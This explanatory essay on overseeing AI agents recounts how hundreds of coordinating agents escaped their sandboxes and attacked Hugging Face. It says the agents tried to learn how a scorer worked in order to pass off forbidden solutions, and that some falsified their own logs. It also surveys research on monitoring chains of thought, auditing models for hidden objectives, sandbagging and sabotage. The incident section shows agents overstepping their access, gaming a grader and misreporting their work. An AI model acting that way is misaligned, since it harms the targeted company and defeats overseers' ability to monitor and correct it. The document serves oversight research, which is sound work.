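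In an online discussion of this example, a reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action they didn't understand, or ask the AI to explain itself. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who rejects them all gives up much of what the AI has learned. Asking for explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI could search for a harmful plan that has a normal-sounding explanation.

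Another participant compared such an AI to a lobbyist, who knows details that a politician has no time to learn, and to a spy, who has seen things that a counterintelligence officer hasn't. The reader objected that in iterated amplification the overseer should see everything the agent sees and have more computing power than the agent. The participant agreed that the comparison was imperfect.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of most of what these agents read, wrote and did, but didn't discover their part in the attack until a week after it ended.

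### Secrets and mysteries

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, divided the unknowns that intelligence analysts face into secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that a spy could steal or a sensor could detect, such as how many missiles a country has. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin could control Russian inflation in a year's time, which Yeltsin himself didn't know. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the same council, makes a similar distinction between puzzles, which the right fact would solve, and mysteries, which depend on future interactions among many people and events.

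If an agent has already formed a plan and doesn't mention it, the plan is a secret, and better access to the agent might reveal it. If the agent will form a plan only when it comes across some opportunity, the plan doesn't exist yet, and even a perfect reading of the agent's internal state would reveal at most a tendency. The overseer then has to forecast what the agent will do from what similar agents have done in similar situations.

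The plan to attack Hugging Face took shape over several days, unlike an intention that researchers plant in a model for a test. At first there was no plan for overseers to discover, and only later did a hidden one exist.

### From an impossible task to an attack

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It describes how the attack grew out of a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a program using only one specified weakness in that program. Its instructions said it would fail if it used another method. The test's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't lead to the flag in 30–40% of the programs.

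On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Late the next day, an agent with an impossible task asked for help on a shared internal service, in a place it had found where other agents could read its messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by the end of July 13 they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

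The agent that first asked for help didn't mention Hugging Face in its request. On the morning of July 9, it noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset that might be useful, and it asked whether anyone had credentials. Another agent found some the next day. Early on July 11, that second agent read private data from a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in all.

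A search of the agents' reasoning on July 7 would probably have found no plan to attack Hugging Face. A search could have found one by the morning of July 9, almost two days before the first successful break-in.

Even then, reading one agent's thoughts wouldn't have been enough. The most prominent coordinator of the agents' earlier projects sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test programs, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection.

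### Who knew what, and when

The table below combines this chronology with the one in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left one another notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI saw examples of both around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Agents taking ExploitGym gained control of an internal service and probed the research network | Responders traced the probing to the test and saw that agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
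| July 4–7 | Heavy traffic from agents made the service fail | Responders found that agents had taken control of it; OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing |
| July 8–10 | Agents set up a new message board and began looking for a way into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the plan |
| July 11–13 | About 700 agents took part in the attack | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
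| July 19–20 | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The two companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

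OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Responders identified the message board on June 27, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't recognise its existence or significance. An overseer made up of many people can therefore fail to act on something that some of them know. Better communication can reduce this problem, which is much more ordinary than that of translating a network's internal state into words.

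The earlier incidents could have supported a forecast, but they couldn't have revealed the plan because it didn't exist yet. On May 13, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed searched for it on Hugging Face using somebody's exposed credential. On May 26, other agents used exposed credentials there. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Someone who put these facts together in early July could reasonably have expected agents with impossible tasks to look for help outside their sandboxes. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would cooperate to attack one particular company.

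OpenAI claims that the system-level guardrails in its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. It ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. The independent investigation did not cover whether the usual protections would have worked, but Wijk and colleagues think the filters OpenAI normally uses to block dangerous cyber activity would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

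### Inferring a motive

The natural explanation for the attack was that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for them. A Hugging Face employee who had helped reconstruct the attack concluded that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", but was finding out what it could do.

Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, came to a somewhat different conclusion. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be marked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a *scorer*, the automated system that marks the test, would read the record of their work and reject any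 flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to know exactly how the scorer worked so that they could make a forbidden solution look legitimate.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't turned on any check on how agents got their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An engineer who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have seen no reason for them to attack anyone.

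To find out how common this motive was, the investigators had AI systems study the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. These systems recorded every motive that each agent expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
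| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents expressed both of the first two motives, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The claim that one mattered more depends on a second classification, meant to identify each agent's main motive. It assigned about 60% of the agents to understanding the scorer and about 30% to finding solutions or records. But an agent might have wanted other agents' records because they could show how the scorer had treated them, so even these two categories overlap. The investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

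OpenAI emphasises the second motive, explaining that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. This doesn't directly contradict the independent account, since most of the sampled agents expressed an interest in both. The accounts still disagree about which motive mattered more, and the evidence for ranking the motives is weaker than the evidence that both were present.

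Many agents may not have had a definite motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help, and hoped to find something interesting to share. If so, asking for an agent's real reason may be like asking exactly what Alice is thinking. More records could show what the agent considered, but they couldn't reveal a precise intention if it never had one.

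A reader of one investigator's personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This explains much of what happened, but some agents also put their own tasks at risk to help the others. One had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to end its run early as an experiment, and it eventually agreed. It already believed that its chance of passing was close to zero, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. OpenAI's training in collaboration may also explain some of this behaviour, but the investigators weren't asked to find out how it had arisen.

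### An investigation that relied on the suspects

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. If each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

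These copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The copy that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the summary, it suggested that the first copy might have made the agent's behaviour sound too concerning.

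Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that either copy was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They faced a small version of the problem of informed oversight, because they had to judge summaries written by a model that had read far more than they had. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model might have exposed some of these errors, though two models can share blind spots.

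Outside readers see even less of the evidence. OpenAI showed the investigators unredacted transcripts but let them publish only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. It could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, these redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

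Nearly everything known about the agents' motives comes from their *chains of thought*, the text a model writes for itself while it works. In a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that this text gives overseers a valuable but fragile opportunity to monitor models. On hard enough tasks, current models have to write down some of their reasoning because they can't do all of it internally. On easier tasks they don't have to, but they may still write down their intentions. Developers could lose this opportunity by training models to make their reasoning look good, or by building models that reason without words.

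In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

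These results make it hard to tell whether an agent that doesn't mention a motive lacks it. If 100 agents all had a certain motive, and each independently had a 2% chance of writing it down, there would be about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them did. If each had a 25% chance, it would be almost impossible for all 100 to leave it out. But copies of the same model aren't independent, and might all leave out the same thing.

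An agent's statement that it wants something is better evidence than its silence, especially during a long and difficult project. A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but the Hugging Face agents had to keep track of their work over days and explain it to one another. Their messages and actions often confirmed what they had written in private. For example, one agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others whether it should. Another reasoned that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security) and vetoed it. The first then wrote that it wouldn't send the email.

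The agents' reasoning predicted their actions less reliably when they had ethical doubts. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that it should hold back from using a powerful credential because of the "huge ethical risks", and as far as the investigators know, it didn't cause the damage it feared. But it kept investigating Hugging Face with credentials it had no right to use. A monitor that treated such doubts as a sign of safety would have been wrong most of the time.

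The agents' openness may have depended partly on whether they expected anyone to read their reasoning. At least 20% of them expressed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, but a search of the transcripts found none that planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that this attitude could come from OpenAI trying not to train on chains of thought, though they aren't sure.

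The same uncertainty affects the finding that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people. A search for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. An agent that never mentioned a human overseer may not have been thinking about one, or may have thought about one without writing it down.

OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought more widely. A monitor that had flagged the request for Hugging Face credentials on July 9 could have given OpenAI almost two days' warning, if someone had recognised the request's importance among the output of tens of thousands of agents. It is unclear how long this check will remain useful, because OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen with its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. If a model's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour, a monitor that reads all of it can still miss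 a plan.

### Records that could have been missing

OpenAI erased the agents' earlier message board when it replaced the internal service on July 6, before anyone had recognised the board's importance. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, so they know much less about how the agents' habits developed than about the attack itself.

Their view of the attack also changed as OpenAI gave them more data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, as OpenAI later estimated. They didn't discover that some agents had falsified parts of their own records until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. The false entries they found were all small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification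 would have been harder to detect.

To check how complete the final collection was, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action in which an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and matched nearly all the others to a particular agent. They estimate that the collection included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the gaps came from technical resets that erased an agent's recent history and from transcripts that ended too early.

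Agents might have altered the messages. OpenAI copied them on July 20, when agents already had enough control over its systems to edit or delete messages. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but can't rule them out.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at once. The investigators don't know why, and nobody can tell from the transcripts what those agents would have done with anything they learned about the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, and what in training caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

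Experiments could answer some of this. For example, researchers could give new copies of the research model the same impossible tasks, truthfully tell half the copies that nobody would check how they got the flag, and see whether only the other half tried to break into other systems. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. But OpenAI put the model into encrypted storage, so the experiment may still be possible.

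## Audits of models trained with a hidden objective

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no way to confirm whether they had identified the agents' motives correctly. Researchers can check the answer if they train a model to pursue a particular objective and then ask people who don't know the objective to find it. They call this an *auditing game*.

### The 2025 game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted a *reward model* would rate highly. A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict human judgements. The hidden objective was therefore a version of the instrumental policy.

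*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained. In the first stage, its training text included invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases when talking to users and to conceal this.

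The researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and held back the other five as a test. The model also acted on biases that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim, because a model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have no reason to show any of the others.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts designed to expose the objective, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

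More access seems to have made it possible to find the hidden objective. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. It was also only one team, and it may have been unlucky.

### Separating the data from the activations

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the same model, search its training data and inspect its activations. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

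The agents needed both the data search and the tools for reading activations, but these tools may have been another way to search the data. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented documents.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a different AI auditor and a new tool, trained only on generic text, that translates activations into sentences. They report that without access to the training data, the auditor found the objective in 12–15% of attempts with this tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other tools for reading activations. So the activations contained the information, but the auditor's ability to extract it depended on the tool.

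More data didn't always help. Auditors that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than auditors that could search all the training data. Auditors with all the data tended to assume that bad behaviour came from the later stages of training, and mostly looked there. Those with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

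### Translating activations into text

Training a translator normally requires examples of correct translations, and nobody has these for activations. A *natural language autoencoder* gets around this by using two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone, and its attempt is AR(*z*). Training minimises the average squared error:

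L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The translators in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A similar proposal for the ELK prize failed because the two systems could have communicated in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the translations, reordering their points and converting the text to French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

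A bigger problem is that the translations often make false claims about the text the model has just read, and further training doesn't make these errors less frequent. An overseer can catch them by looking at the text, but can't check a claim about the model's aims in the same way. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, and when they recur in the translations of neighbouring words.

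A language model processes text in successive layers, and the auditor also has to choose the right one to read. One translator read a layer just before the middle of the network, and its output mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. The output of another, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates, and Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every word of a long transcript.

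In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It produces a list of words instead of sentences. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, that a small change in the activation at position *t* has on the final layer, at that position and at later positions *t*′. Averaging over many prompts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A word can appear on the list even if the model never says it.

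In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens picked out "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it picked out "secretly" and "trick". These words are easy to interpret for someone who already knows what the model was trained for, but an auditor who didn't know would have to notice them among many others. The basic version of the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

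### Better ways to ask

An overseer who can't read a model's activations may still learn a lot by asking it better questions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some models to keep a word secret, others to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, and others to act on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that they had it. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

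The most effective methods didn't use activations. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's next message. With these methods, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction or the user's gender correctly over 90% of the time. The methods worked less well for the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped. Tools for reading activations also improved the guesses, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so its activations during a refusal may not contain the secret.

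In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming problems. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

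| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus test conversations from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that sets up many user messages for the model to write | 53.2% |
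| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

The investigator also missed evidence its tools had found. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might have made the connection.

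### Clearing innocent models

AuditBench does not penalise an investigator for making nine wrong guesses, and every model the investigator examines has something hidden. In a real audit, the investigator also has to recognise models that have nothing hidden.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute that tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, or perform below their true ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the team could give them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

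The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

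Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way, without finding out which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training.

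### Are planted objectives easier to find?

The main objection to all these games is that a planted objective may leave clues that a naturally acquired one wouldn't. In the 2025 game, the training data contained documents that explained the objective almost completely. In ordinary training, the data responsible for an unwanted objective might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

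Planting a secret in a model can also leave traces in its activations. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on little except the secret and examples of keeping it, and tools for reading activations then worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their models may be easier to audit than models in which a concerning behaviour emerges more diffusely.

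I think another difficulty is that a naturally acquired aim may have no single correct description. The experimenters in 2025 could mark a report right or wrong because they had written the objective down, but nobody could do so for any of the Hugging Face agents that had no definite motive.

Experimenters deliberately make their models hard to audit by training them not to confess, which ordinary training might not do. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to plan it in writing. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this, though it might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

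The translation tool also helped explain a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that, long before it replied, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is only partial evidence against the objection, because the model wasn't hiding anything and the fault wasn't an objective.

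In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate varied with how the hidden behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble more.

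### Audits in system cards

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model and its testing. In 2025, Anthropic used automated auditing agents for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, it also used the translation tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

In one case, Mythos Preview was supposed to complete a training task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written output didn't explain the line, but the translations described it as a way to mislead the grader.

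The translations also suggest that models often suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It found them in less than 1% of real conversations. A transcript counted if any of 50 randomly chosen translations mentioned a test, so the figures can be used to compare situations but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. Unspoken suspicion matters for every other part of an audit, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

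In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a researcher who normally carries out these audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

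On its own, the automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but neither its overall summaries nor its average scores reflected them. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One wrote in its reasoning, "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would catch a model that sabotaged Anthropic openly.

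Anthropic trained the models in this test, built the tools and employed the auditor. Some outside checking is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, and Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model from the 2025 game. It has also published the code for its translation tool, which anyone can try on openly available models. But outsiders can't repeat the readings of Claude's activations, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally couldn't see inside a model before its release. Those auditors had roughly the same access as the one team that failed to find the hidden objective.

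## Facts a language model holds but does not state

The auditors in these games looked for secrets that experimenters had planted. A language model can also fail to state an ordinary fact from its training text, such as which company makes a particular bus, even when there is no reason to hide it.

Counting wrong answers doesn't show how often a model holds a fact but doesn't state it. A model that names the wrong company may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it and still given a different answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases by looking at how a model ranks many possible answers, as well as which one it gives.

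### Ranking the possible answers

Their measure, K, pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three such scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

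Their *internal* score came from a linear probe like those in the orbit experiments, but this one was a small classifier, trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It takes the activations *h* that one layer of the model produces while reading a question and a candidate answer, and converts them into a probability that the answer is correct:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose *w* and *b* using questions they know the answers to.

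One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
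| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model would usually answer "BMW", and ranking the answers by its probability of producing them gets only three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer is true gets five right, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied. The probe gets all eight right, so its K is 1, which is 60% higher than the best external K of 0.625. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so it would reject all six answers if it were used to accept or reject them one at a time.

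The full test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the probe beat every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external one, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The 40% figure compares one probe with the best of three external scores, so it doesn't mean that the models did not express 40% of what they knew.

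For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Luck probably explains only a few of these cases. All the samples were wrong for 56% of questions, and the probe ranked the correct answer first for about one in eight of those. A random ranking would do so about one time in 51 if there were 50 different wrong answers.

### Better questions and a better threshold

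A fact that never appears in 1,000 replies to one question may still appear in reply to another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at any activations. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also usually answer four separate questions about it.

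GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When the models could reason before answering, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11–12%. Much of the difficulty came from the direction of the question. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that venue, though it can often pick the right band from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems buried in a model's activations may often be recoverable with the right prompt.

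If so, an overseer can narrow this gap with more varied questions and more computation. But the most effective prompt in this experiment was the text just before the fact in a published article. An overseer who has that article can read the fact there without asking the model. If nobody has written the fact down, there is no such passage to use as a prompt.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli describe an even simpler way to recover unstated knowledge. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, but the model's own output scores did so 89% of the time. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", usually by a larger margin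 when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's ranking was barely better than that of the output scores (98.9% compared with 98.0%).

A badly placed threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. This is more of a problem for studies like *Inside-Out*, because a probe that seems to detect what a model knows may only be detecting that wrong answers look different. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which removes clues about how hard the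 question is but not clues in the wording of the answers.

### Searching for truth without labels

These probes learn from questions with known answers. An overseer who wants to go beyond what people know would prefer a method that doesn't need any. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one, called *contrast-consistent search*. It takes a claim and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

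L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second is small when the probe is confident. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues tested this method on a group of ten datasets and found that it did better than asking the model directly.

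Properties other than truth can also hold for a claim and fail for its denial. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes. A probe that gives 1 to whatever Alice agrees with and 0 to the opposite has a loss of exactly zero, whether or not Alice is right. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method sometimes finds a character's opinion instead of the truth. The loss also doesn't indicate which end of the scale means "true", so researchers usually try both and report the better result, which still requires knowing some correct answers.

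In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Alex Mallen and colleagues then tested probes on models they had trained to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared in the prompt, but to answer correctly for Alice. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually recovered the right answer on Bob's too, especially from the middle layers. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have failed on Bob's prompts, so these probes behaved more like the direct translator than one might have feared.

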